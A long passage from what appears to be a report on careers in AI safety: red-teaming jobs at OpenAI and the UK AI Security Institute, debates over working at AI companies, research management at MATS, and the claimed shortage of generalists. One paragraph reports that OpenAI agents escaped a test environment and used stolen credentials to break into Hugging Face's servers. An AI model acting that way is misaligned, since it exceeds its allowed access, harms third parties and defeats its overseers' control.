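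METR may have a greater need for people to design and judge tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program cannot reliably score this kind of work, so METR needs people who know the subject well enough to judge it. Inventing evaluations is close to what the task bounty paid for, and in late 2026 people still did it better than the models METR tested.

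## Staff posts at AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's salaried red-teamers design the tests, judge what outside testers find, and run some of the bounties that outsiders compete for. Two jobs on its careers site, one in cybersecurity and one in biology, are on the Intelligence and Investigations team, which looks for and tries to stop abuse of OpenAI's products.

### Red-team specialists at OpenAI

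According to OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist*, the cybersecurity specialist tests how much a model could help a real attacker and whether its safeguards would hold up. Much of this work requires judgement. For example, if a model writes working attack code, the specialist has to decide whether the code would be reliable outside the test and whether attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The specialist also checks for over-refusal, such as when a model won't explain a flaw to someone trying to fix it. The job also includes writing software to automate tests, trying to hijack agents, and reviewing some of the reports sent to the public safety bounty.

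OpenAI wants deep experience in either cybersecurity or model evaluation, a working knowledge of the other, and the ability to write code. It doesn't ask for a degree, publications or a minimum number of years' experience. A penetration tester could apply without having done research, but a contestant who can only write jailbreaks would struggle to qualify. The salary is $198,000 to $320,000 plus equity, and the job is in San Francisco or Seattle, with three days a week in the office. Even the bottom of that range is more than a contractor on Trajectory Labs' top rate would earn in a full year of unbroken work.

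The biology job requires much more experience. For its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI looks for at least eight years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, as well as experience running operations or programmes. Experience with AI evaluations helps but is not required. The specialist leads the biology testing and manages the private biology bounty, which includes updating its questions, reviewing applications, inviting experts they know of, and making the final check on a submission before OpenAI pays. One employee therefore has a lot of say over who can compete for the $50,000 prize. The salary is $158,400 to $320,000 plus equity, and the specialist can work remotely within the United States.

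OpenAI also pays people to work out what it should be testing for. In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a threat modeller job there at $325,000. The person hired would identify and forecast the catastrophic risks that OpenAI's strongest models might create.

### Why companies promote their own engineers

Other staff build the safety measures into the product. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed, and its 2026 report distinguishes safety research at the leading AI companies from implementation. Researchers try out new ideas, and implementation engineers build the successful ones into systems that customers use.

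The second job is hard because a change that makes a model safer can make it worse at something else. Suppose researchers learn how to train a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents. An engineer then has to add this training to the product without making the model worse at coding, less accurate, or unwilling to help a chemistry teacher. According to MATS Research, people can't study this work outside the companies, and the work takes senior software engineering skills that usually come from years in industry. Companies therefore fill these posts largely from their own engineers, who already know the systems and the standards for changing them.

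This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. MATS Research calls the report a synthesis of impressions and does not say how many of the 23 people worked at AI companies. The report can't show how often companies hire outsiders for implementation.

A research fellowship seems to be poor preparation for these jobs. Fellows with a particular skill, such as evaluating language models, may have a chance at a company, but the job would be in safety research. An outsider who doesn't want to do research can offer knowledge that the company's engineers lack, as OpenAI's two specialists do, or could join as an ordinary engineer and try to transfer. Transferring would probably mean working on the company's products first, which is the kind of job that critics of the companies object to most.

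### Working for the government instead

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, can test leading models without working for a company that sells them. They get access to several models before release. The institute's red team has three groups. The alignment group looks for models that might deceive people, sabotage research or copy themselves out of a company's control. The misuse group attacks the safeguards meant to stop people from using models to do harm. The control group tests measures for containing a model that is itself trying to do harm.

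Much of the red team's work is research, despite its name. For *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, even junior applicants must have completed at least one substantial project in AI safety, security or alignment that involved serious engineering and experiment design. Experience in security may be enough for some other jobs. In the undated advertisement *Cyber Security researcher*, the institute looked for people active in the security community who had built automated tools for red-teaming or measured their effects. The core requirements were to work at least four days a week for at least two years, partly in the London office.

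Operations and other non-technical staff don't need a research record either. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for these roles submit a CV, have two to four interviews and sometimes give a presentation or do a take-home task. Technical applicants also submit a short statement and do one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test.

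For applicants to the institute, nationality can matter more than research experience. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but for non-technical posts it has to follow civil service rules, which generally require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar. An American living in the United States could therefore be sponsored for a red-teaming job but would probably be ineligible for a job managing the red team's budget.

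Security vetting can make the technical route harder for people who have recently moved to the UK. The red team strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Recent arrivals could therefore be at a disadvantage even if they meet the nationality rule.

The institute also takes people on consulting contracts and on secondment (on loan from another employer). It says their benefits may differ from those of regular staff but doesn't set out the terms. It calls itself the largest team in the world dedicated to understanding the risks of advanced AI, but its careers page doesn't give a headcount.

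Most offers for the red team fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its standing advertisement, which the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board also lists. *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* gives the same range. Each salary combines base pay and a "technical allowance", and staff can spend both as they like. The institute's pension contribution is 28.97% of base pay alone, which adds about £11,500 a year at the lowest level and £21,600 at the highest.

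OpenAI generally pays much more. At $1.30 to the pound, the institute's top salary is about $189,000, which is below the bottom of OpenAI's range for a cybersecurity specialist, and it comes without equity. The institute's pension contribution, worth about $28,000, brings the total to about $217,000. That is above the bottom of OpenAI's range, but the range goes up to $320,000.

The AI Security Institute pays well, though, by the standards of British public research. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute was offering £45,505 to £51,465 for a post in its Offensive Security Unit, which is part of a government programme on AI security. According to an advertisement for similar work there, applicants need a record of relevant output, but unusually this can consist of software tools, reported security flaws or results in hacking contests instead of publications. Bug-bounty hunters might have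 a better chance of being hired there than by the AI Security Institute's alignment group, but they would earn at least £13,500 a year less.

People also move between the institute and the companies. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work, is now the institute's chief technology officer. Jasmine Wang led a team at the institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025.

### Whether to work for an AI company at all

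Many people in AI safety think AI companies are creating the danger that their safety staff are supposed to reduce. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives both sides and concludes that "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) revised the advice because events in the year after publication had made them more concerned about such jobs.

The main argument for joining is access. Staff can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and they work with the people who decide how to release a model. A person in the right job could therefore reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Good practice can also spread between companies. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous its models become. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to produce similar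 policies the next year.

There is less evidence that individual employees change what a company does. *What should you do next?*, an 80,000 Hours page partly for company staff, gives three examples. In the first, OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in return, which is real influence, but over lobbying rather than a product. The other two examples are Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, and both had their influence after leaving. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture.

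The case against taking these jobs is that most of them help the companies build powerful AI sooner, which leaves everyone less time to make it safe. Safety work can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely considered an alignment technique because it makes models easier to control. It also made them more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but the experts it consulted disagree about which research does.

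Critics also think safety staff make a company look more responsible than it is. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, worried that OpenAI would use its safety staff for "safety-washing" and to gain influence over regulation. Raemon's main complaint was that OpenAI had been reckless and manipulative. Until May 2024 it had used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Two groups of alignment researchers had left, and several people in the second had said they no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly.

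Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI if they arrived with a clear plan and could resist pressure to go along with their colleagues. A job board can't select for those qualities, and the applicants it sends may know little about the company. It also gives OpenAI free advertising.

The job board's manager replied under the post that listing a job doesn't mean endorsing the employer. 80,000 Hours had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The manager argued that security jobs are valuable even at a reckless company, because it is still better if nobody steals its models. Raemon found this somewhat plausible and admitted having no decisive answer, but thought OpenAI should find its own security staff. Over the following month, 80,000 Hours rewrote the warnings on its OpenAI listings, which Raemon called an improvement.

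A commenter asked who would benefit from the listings, since anyone qualified for a safety post at OpenAI must already know that the company exists. If so, a listing mainly signals approval. This is a good objection to listing research jobs but a weaker one for practitioner posts. The commenter made an exception for information security because people with those skills might not think of applying. A biosecurity expert with eight years in a government laboratory might not think of it either.

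Another commenter thought OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for someone who cared about safety to have them. Raemon replied that the departures suggested such people had achieved little there. 80,000 Hours is sceptical when people excuse harmful work by saying that someone else would do it. A company usually offers a job to whoever it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do it less well. A good engineer in a harmful job therefore does more harm than their replacement would, and a good red-teamer may do more good. What the job involves matters more than whether someone else would take it.

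In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It expects to lose few readers, because about 88% of the board's users had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs since 2025. It says a minimum standard for impact makes clear to readers "what we think the best options are". The board also lists some jobs mainly for the career capital they provide.

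That makes the earlier defence harder for a casual reader to follow. 80,000 Hours can recommend a job without endorsing the employer, but a reader who knows that the board is for the "best options" will probably take a listing as a good sign about both the job and the employer. Marking which jobs are listed for their direct impact and which for career capital would help. The July announcement promises to make this clearer, but the promise covers junior jobs outside AI.

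### How freely staff can speak

Equity often rewards people for staying at a company, which can keep them there after they have come to distrust it. 80,000 Hours warns that some people stay longer than they think they should. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity to do so. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. His posts drew attention that few people who give up equity could expect. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, they reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

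Three dismissals at OpenAI raised the question of what staff can say while they work there. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact there, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

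OpenAI told the press that the three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI cited a "thorough investigation" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company has not given details.

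Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he had support from senior staff and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

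Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department hadn't removed it after she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. On her account this was a trivial reason to fire someone, but it has less to do with safety than the other two cases.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying in good faith to help an investigation, especially if the rule is new or unclear. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish, and the three have their reputations to protect. Without that evidence, nobody outside the company can tell whether it punished them for their safety work.

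Korbak and colleagues write in the letter that staff could raise concerns and argue openly until the week of the dismissals, and that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They now fear that former colleagues will keep quiet. They also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end METR's access, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of the four groups that would examine its models from inside the company.

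The risk is probably greatest for staff whose jobs require them to share information with outsiders. OpenAI's biosafety specialist, for example, will manage outside researchers who test for dangerous biological knowledge. Nathan Labenz lost his place as an unpaid tester in 2022 after talking to people outside the company. A salaried employee has more to lose, and would be wise to get written permission before sharing anything sensitive.

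## Research managers and generalists: MATS and the Generator Residency

People who want a salary and daily contact with safety research, but don't want to join an AI company or do the research themselves, can become research managers. They help several projects at once with planning, coaching and coordination, and leave the main research decisions to others. MATS employs research managers in Berkeley and London, and some of them have written about the job.

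### A research manager's week

A MATS fellow usually meets their mentor for half an hour a week to discuss results and what to try next. The research manager helps with nearly everything else, mostly in one-to-one conversations. They may check that a fellow did what they planned, or help with a quarrel with a collaborator, job applications or poor sleep. The manager also comments on drafts, helps fellows and mentors communicate, and tells MATS about problems that several fellows share.

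Three current and former managers described the work in a recruiting post for MATS. Jeffrey Heninger, who used to work on nuclear fusion and teach physics, says the job is somewhere between research and tutoring. Some fellows want to discuss technical details with him, some need a schedule, and others need to talk about the strain of the programme. Avery Griffin says a good manager can find out in a 30-minute conversation how someone is doing, including things they don't mention. Daniel Filan spends most of his time talking to fellows and mentors, but he has also helped choose mentors and co-authored one fellow's paper.

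Filan also reports that fellows estimate, on average, that research management helps them get 18% more done. For a manager with six fellows, that adds up to 108% of one fellow's output, or about what an extra fellow would contribute. Filan thinks the numbers could be right but isn't sure. They may well be too high, because the fellows are judging the help of someone they know and probably like.

If the estimate is right, managers are good value. An extra fellow would cost MATS $13,000 a month in stipend and computing, or $156,000 over a full year, plus housing, meals and travel. A manager in Berkeley earns about the same, but helps MATS get more out of the mentors it already has. An extra fellow would also need a mentor, and Filan regards good mentorship as a serious bottleneck for the field.

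### Pay and requirements

MATS pays research managers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London for a 40-hour week, according to its *Research Manager* (2026). Senior managers, who also lead up to four other managers, can earn $200,000 in Berkeley or £150,000 in London. OpenAI's cybersecurity red-teamers start at $198,000, so moving from MATS to an AI company could still mean a large raise. In London, MATS pays about as much as the UK AI Security Institute pays its red team.

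MATS asks for a degree in science, technology or the social sciences, or equivalent experience. Applicants also need two to five years' experience in some mix of project management, people management, research, policy and mentoring. They should share MATS's mission and know the basic ideas behind catastrophic AI risk. An engineering project manager who has never done research could meet all these requirements.

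The managers themselves ask for more in their recruiting post. They say that being friendly and supportive isn't enough without a technical background, and that research managers often have advanced degrees in technical subjects. All three had done research. Filan studied for a doctorate in AI, Heninger worked in plasma physics, and Griffin had been a MATS fellow. Someone with an excellent management record might still get in, but would probably be competing with former researchers.

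People can try the work part-time. Mentors at Algoverse, an AI research programme, manage student teams and comment on their plans and papers. Algoverse doesn't expect mentors to be technical experts, and it gives them training and a weekly check-in. Teaching at ML4Good, a bootcamp, or leading a BlueDot discussion group uses some of the same skills. A rejection from MATS isn't necessarily final, as one manager got an offer three months after being turned down.

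Applicants should also check what "research manager" means at each employer. At the UK AI Security Institute, for example, the work differs significantly from the coaching job at MATS.

### Three months as a manager

In May 2026, a researcher who had managed six groups on a programme called MARS argued on LessWrong that even people who want to be researchers might gain from managing for a while. The advice was for people who have done some technical research but haven't yet found a full-time job. They could take a three-month contract as a manager on a fellowship instead of joining another one as a junior researcher.

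A manager on such a contract might support five groups, each with a mentor and three or four junior researchers. A researcher would need more than a year to work on five projects. The manager sees five styles of mentoring and learns which mistakes teams keep making. They also practise setting priorities and dividing up work, which they will need to do if they ever lead a group.

By the end, the manager knows five established researchers and 15 to 20 newcomers, some of whom will soon have jobs at safety organisations. Any of them could make an introduction, and the mentors could write references. The manager can also put on their CV that they ran five teams whose work led to, say, three accepted papers.

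The researcher acknowledged that managers make no progress on their own research, may lose momentum on unfinished projects, and can find the work emotionally taxing. The researcher also admitted that the comparison wasn't fair, because it was meant to point out benefits of managing that people overlook. It is probably better to have a first-author paper before taking a manager's contract.

That last condition excludes many people who might want the advice, since someone looking for a first research job often has no such paper. The contacts may also be less useful than they sound, because a mentor who has watched someone run meetings can vouch for their tact and organisation but hasn't seen them design an experiment. A junior researcher gets to know only one mentor, but that mentor sees their research and may hire them.

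The contract makes most sense for people who already have good papers and want to lead a team, or who suspect they would rather manage than do research. The researcher who recommended it had returned to research through another fellowship, but was considering moving into management permanently.

### Leaving research for good

In October 2025, a former technical researcher went further and urged others to consider "atypical" careers in AI safety, such as research management, programme management, grantmaking, political advocacy, communications and founding organisations. They had almost turned down a job co-directing the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, but moved abroad to take it, planning to return to research after a year. Instead, they found they preferred running things and were soon managing the staff, hiring and programmes of a multimillion-dollar research organisation.

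Part of the argument was that far fewer people apply to manage programmes or research than apply for research fellowships, some of which get thousands of applicants for fewer than 30 places. Few applicants for the management jobs understand how research works, so a former researcher would stand out. Someone who tries such a job and dislikes it can go back to research.

Another part was that AI may take over research and engineering sooner than it takes over managing people and setting an organisation's strategy. The former researcher acknowledged that this prediction can also support staying in research. If AI will soon do most safety research, human researchers have only a short time in which to make a difference, and the good ones should perhaps use it.

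AI is also taking over some of the generalists' work. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, reported in 2026 that it had received so many applications that it had to get better at automating large parts of its operations and screening. Its staff grew from three to 12 in the same year, so automation hasn't yet reduced the number of people it needs.

Commenters asked for figures on how many people apply for the jobs outside research. One suggested that these jobs could be just as competitive, because a much wider range of people can apply. The original argument included good evidence that research fellowships are hard to get into, but no application figures for the other jobs and little evidence that they are easier to get.

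### The claimed shortage of generalists

Kairos and Constellation argued in April 2026 that generalists had become harder to find than researchers. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers*, by Topaz, Covarrubias and colleagues, bases this on two years of running training programmes, the organisations' own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior people at AI safety organisations.

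By their count, about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Seven other programmes, which cover journalism, communications, entrepreneurship, American policy, European policy and the running of university groups, would train about 300. None of the seven trains people specifically to be programme managers or chiefs of staff.

Topaz and colleagues report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy outside research may get hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who meet the core requirements. These are a strong commitment to the mission, general competence and "context", meaning knowledge of the field's ideas, organisations and disputes.

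They blame the lack of a career path. Each step in a research career gives the next employer something to judge, whereas a would-be generalist typically runs a university group and then hopes that someone hires them. Employers don't want to give important work to untested people, so those people have nowhere to prove themselves. Newcomers could start their own projects more easily several years ago, when the field had fewer organisations to coordinate with and more work that was obviously unclaimed.

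Topaz and colleagues argue that a shortage of generalists now does more than a shortage of researchers to stop the field from turning money and ideas into results, though they don't claim that generalists do more good than researchers. They expect much more philanthropic money in the next two or three years, and they think additional researchers are becoming less useful, especially those outside the top 10%.

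### Hard ops and soft ops

Topaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of operations work to explain why hundreds of applicants may not be enough. "Hard ops" covers finance, law, human resources and similar functions. An organisation can usually fill these posts with experienced professionals who know little about AI safety. "Soft ops" covers programme management, talent management and general-purpose jobs, where Topaz and colleagues think knowledge of the field matters more than professional expertise.

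The difference is clearest in a small organisation, where an accountant does roughly the same work as anywhere else, but a programme manager might have to decide which researchers to invite to a workshop, which projects to fund, or whether a new group of applicants is worth pursuing. A manager who doesn't know which problems the field considers urgent could run the workshop efficiently but invite the wrong people.

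The careers of three panellists at a BlueDot event in May 2026 fit this pattern. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, Yordanos Asmare spent over a decade in recruitment and operations before leading people operations at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Joping Chai worked in consulting, online retail and the Singaporean public service before becoming people and operations manager at Apollo Research. Helena Tran, who manages a training programme at Constellation, previously founded a university AI safety group. Asmare and Chai came from outside the field and work largely in human resources, a hard-ops function, while Tran came from inside it and works in soft ops.

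People disagree about how long it takes to learn enough for soft ops. Someone who does this work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects commented that a good manager can pick up a new field in two or three weeks. One of Topaz's co-authors replied that AI safety is unusually hard to learn, because newcomers start with mistaken ideas about its priorities. In that co-author's experience, learning the field can take months, and people often fail. Larger organisations can split the work into narrower jobs that need less knowledge of the field.

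Nobody has measured how long experienced outsiders take to pick up the context. An organisation could learn a lot by hiring a few and comparing their decisions with colleagues' after one month and after six. The answer matters a great deal for the shortage. If context takes three weeks, employers are rejecting good managers over something they could teach in the first month. But a small organisation could hardly justify the risk of hiring them if it takes six months and half never acquire it.

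### How well the evidence holds up

Kairos and Constellation had a new training programme to promote, and their hiring figures are anecdotal. The two organisations don't name the employers or say how many vacancies they counted, because they hadn't asked permission to publish the results.

The estimate of zero to five suitable applicants per non-research vacancy mainly concerns posts that need more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides. These posts are the hardest to fill, and they exclude most accountants and lawyers. The estimate may well be right for these posts, but it doesn't describe operations jobs in general. It therefore makes the shortage look larger than it would across all non-research jobs.

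The comparison of training programmes is weaker. The 300 places outside research make up 11% to 13% of all training places. If there are between five and fifteen researchers for each person in a non-research job, non-researchers make up about 6% to 17% of the field. Relative to the size of each group, the field trains non-researchers at about the same rate as researchers.

There could still be a shortage of the generalists that Kairos has in mind. Many of the 300 are training for journalism or policy, and most of the university organisers still intend to become researchers. Topaz and colleagues estimate that existing field-building programmes produce only five to ten generalists a year who get hired. But managers and operations staff can learn most of their skills in ordinary jobs, so they need special programmes less than researchers do.

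Research programmes also supply some of the missing staff. Topaz and colleagues say fellows rarely go on to non-research jobs, but Griffin went from a MATS fellowship to research management. A research background is probably the best preparation for that job in particular, and the surplus of would-be researchers could help fill such posts.

A small interview study, *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026), gives some independent evidence, since its authors learned of the Kairos argument only when they were finishing their draft. They contacted about 20 organisations and drew on seven interviews with six people, plus one written reply. Most of the participants worked in field-building or governance, so technical organisations barely feature.

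One participant, who matches people with jobs, said that about half of the posts they filled in a year were close to operations. This shows demand for such staff but not a shortage, since the posts were filled. The leader of a small research organisation said that hiring generalists wasn't among its main problems, because a referral had recently filled its operations post. Several other participants had got little from advertising openly.

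Participants did see a shortage of people with years of experience in management, communications or dealing with institutions, though they had no trouble finding young, motivated generalists with ties to the community. Several thought an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One commenter doubted this and suspected that people who say it have low standards.

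In its announcement for the May panel, BlueDot said that "two recent analyses" had reached the same diagnosis about generalists, but didn't name them. They were probably the Kairos argument and the interview study, which appeared around the same time. If so, BlueDot overstated how much they agreed. The study found that the problem was uneven and mostly at the senior end, whereas Kairos and Constellation were proposing to train junior people.

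Those reporting a shortage are also less independent of one another than they look. Topaz and colleagues refer readers to Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving and to 80,000 Hours for similar views. Later in 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years, and Kairos thanked Bergal and her team for "substantially shaping" its strategy. Coefficient Giving and Kairos may both be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

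Salaries are better evidence that employers want these people. With the new money, Kairos advertised generalist jobs at $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its programme managers and heads of programmes could earn $140,000 to $195,000, or up to $270,000 there. These are high salaries for nonprofit work, and Kairos was recruiting for ten roles when it had 12 staff.

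Experienced managers who know the field seem to be scarce, and employers will pay for them. The evidence that generalists are scarcer than researchers is weaker. Research also has a shortage of senior people, which is why fellowships struggle to find mentors and junior researchers struggle to find jobs. In both kinds of work, beginners can hear that the field badly needs people and still be rejected everywhere they apply.

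### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, which ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents received a stipend of $6,000 a month (about $15,000 over the 11 weeks), housing, travel, project funding and a desk at Constellation. The organisers planned for residents to spend the first few weeks developing ideas and meeting people, then carry out a project alone or in a group. Mentors would come from organisations such as METR and the AI Futures Project. Some residents could stay for another three months.

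About 1,500 people applied to the residency, according to an EA Forum comment correcting someone who had heard 6,000. The organisers took 27, or one in 56. An unsuccessful applicant commented under *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship* that this research fellowship had 30 places for more than 3,000 applications. SPAR, which is part-time and remote, expected to accept well over 500 people from 6,000 applications. By these figures, the residency was somewhat easier to get into than ERA, one of the most competitive research fellowships, but much harder than SPAR.

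These come closest to the competition figures that the commenters asked for in 2025, and they don't suggest that leaving research is an easy option. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* recounts that rejected applicants made a similar point at the BlueDot panel, asking how a field so short of generalists could turn so many away.

One possible answer is that few of the 1,500 were suitable, though the residency's admission rate is weak evidence of this. If the "hundreds" of applications for a typical job means about 300, five suitable applicants would be 1.7% of the total, almost the same as the 1.8% that the residency admitted. But the organisers had planned for at most 30 residents, so they would have rejected nearly everyone however good the applicants were. They haven't said how many they would have taken with more room, which would be a much better test of the shortage.

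Their recruiting also favoured people already in the community. In a reply on LessWrong, one of the people behind the residency said outreach had focused "very intensely" on organisers of EA and AI safety groups. This makes sense if context takes a long time to learn, but it helps experienced managers from other industries less.

### What the residents did

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the residents' projects. Some worked directly for an organisation or a senior person. Matt Handzel was chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting a new organisation, and spent much of his time writing job descriptions and approaching candidates. Eliana Du did a similar job for Nicole Ross, who runs events and hosts visitors at Constellation. Du's tasks ranged from handling Ross's emails to helping to search for a chief executive. Andrew Wei worked on recruiting and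 strategy at METR.

Others started new projects. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a free three-day workshop for mid-career and senior professionals considering a move into AI safety. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field, found that new managers typically got no training, and began testing a series of workshops for them. Chanden Climaco invited 40 leading competitive debaters to a weekend about AI risk. Bryan Sukidi built a shared database of people who had gone through AI safety programmes or hiring rounds.

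A few projects were closer to research. Matthew Kenney made a tool for interviewing AI models about their own welfare and checking whether their answers were consistent. Dillon Nguyen and Vy Tran helped the AI Futures Project launch *AI 2040: Plan A* by proofreading it, fixing the website and checking some of the modelling by hand.

At least 15 of the 27 residents worked mainly on recruiting, training or placing other people. This gives some support to a complaint, relayed by a commenter on *On revolutionary love in AI safety*, that the field is turning into "a pyramid selling scheme". According to the complaint, the easiest way to get paid is to encourage newcomers, who in turn get paid most easily by encouraging more. The commenter didn't think anyone was acting in bad faith, but worried that the people who run training programmes were losing touch with the researchers they were training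 people to join.

The complaint is fair only if the new people mostly end up recruiting others. A workshop that brings an experienced finance director to a research organisation is useful, and so is a recruiter who finds METR a good engineer. Data on where participants worked a year later would show how often this happens.

The Generator Residency's organisers hoped to place most of the residents who wanted jobs in full-time posts within 12 months, by August 2027. They haven't published any interim figures. For comparison, *Astra Fellowship* reports that 80% of the first group on Constellation's five-month fellowship in research and strategy found full-time AI safety jobs. Generalists could do better than that if they really are in short supply, or worse if employers mainly want senior people.

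Kairos has a longer record with its other programmes. It identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in them. An AI agent searched for former participants and staff checked the results by hand, so the number is probably reliable, though it may be too low. But Kairos doesn't say how many people took part in total, and SPAR alone now takes hundreds in each round. Many of them are students, who may not have been looking for a job.

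### Programmes that followed

Other organisations have started programmes for generalists since April. MATS created its founding and field-building track because it too concluded that organisations lacked managers. According to its *Founding and Field-Building*, the field has more promising ideas than "general managers" to carry them out. Founders, chief executives and programme directors advise fellows every week, and some fellows can continue for another six to 12 months.

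Parts of this track are for people with a strong record. One group of mentors asks for either experience running an AI safety programme or an impressive career outside the field. MATS gives as examples helping a startup grow as an early employee, or spending five years at a top consultancy with faster promotion than usual. A recent graduate would have a better chance with Gen Stream, a new programme in London. Its founders are early-career generalists who had trouble getting into the field themselves, and they care more about judgement and competence than credentials. They warn that a round may not run if too few suitable people apply.

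*Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*, a guide from people involved in the residency, says would-be generalists most often drop out after learning about the field but before they have anything to show a fellowship. It suggests that students run a university group, which can involve events, strategy and recruiting in the same week. Professionals can take a small project without waiting for a job. SPAR began offering such projects in August 2026, with mentors from Constellation, Kairos and elsewhere. These projects could be a useful first step, but they are unpaid and take time that people with families and full-time jobs may not have.

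### Senior operations jobs

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* is a 2026 review of senior management and operations work, and its main readers are people with long careers behind them. It reports two surveys of AI safety organisations, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. In both, the hardest posts to fill were in senior management and operations, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior programme manager. The interview study found the same shortage.

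A chief operating officer helps set an organisation's strategy and builds the systems for carrying it out, such as those for hiring, pay and management. A chief of staff does work that a leader would otherwise have to do. One told 80,000 Hours that running a hiring round and drafting public statements was valuable partly because it freed the chief executive to do other things. A recruiting lead finds candidates, designs tests for them and runs the hiring process. In a small organisation, any of them may also have to do routine administration.

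80,000 Hours thinks the ideal candidate has managed operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100. Few people have this experience and know AI safety well. Demand for them may rise further, since some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years. One nonprofit known to 80,000 Hours plans to grow from about 40 staff to 80 within a year.

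The review gives three reasons why employers want senior staff who already know the field. The first is that senior staff make decisions on the leaders' behalf, and need to understand why, for example, an organisation that expects a catastrophe within ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary charity. The second is that people work better where they share the mission, and the third is that existing staff are too busy to teach newcomers.

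The last reason is partly the employers' own choice. An organisation that spends months looking for the perfect chief operating officer could have spent some of that time training a very good one. A few organisations have started training people through reading groups, conferences and mentoring. 80,000 Hours also says that the requirements are lower for well-defined work such as setting up IT or human resources systems, and Topaz and colleagues make a similar point about hard ops.

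More often, organisations promote their junior staff. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in exchange for someone who could stand in for the leaders on strategy. Even if the shortage is of senior people, the best argument for a programme like the Generator Residency is that today's junior programme manager could be running operations in a few years. But promoting from within is slow for organisations that want to double in size within a year, and new managers will often learn by making mistakes with real teams.

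80,000 Hours recommends this career to people who suit it, but warns that researchers get more recognition, much of the work is making everyday decisions, and experienced managers could often earn more in business. Its advisers sometimes call a few years on lower pay an "impact sabbatical". The phrase implies that the person can go back to their old career, which is easier for a consultant on good terms with their firm than for someone who has left a senior post in a shrinking industry.

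Several hiring managers recommended part-time contracts or consulting for people who can't take that risk. The employer sees the person's work before offering a permanent job, and the person learns about the field while keeping another source of income. 80,000 Hours admits such contracts can be hard to find at first. Career advice seldom lists them as a separate step, and people often get them through a conference or by writing to an organisation directly.

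## A freelance designer's route into the field, 2025 to 2026

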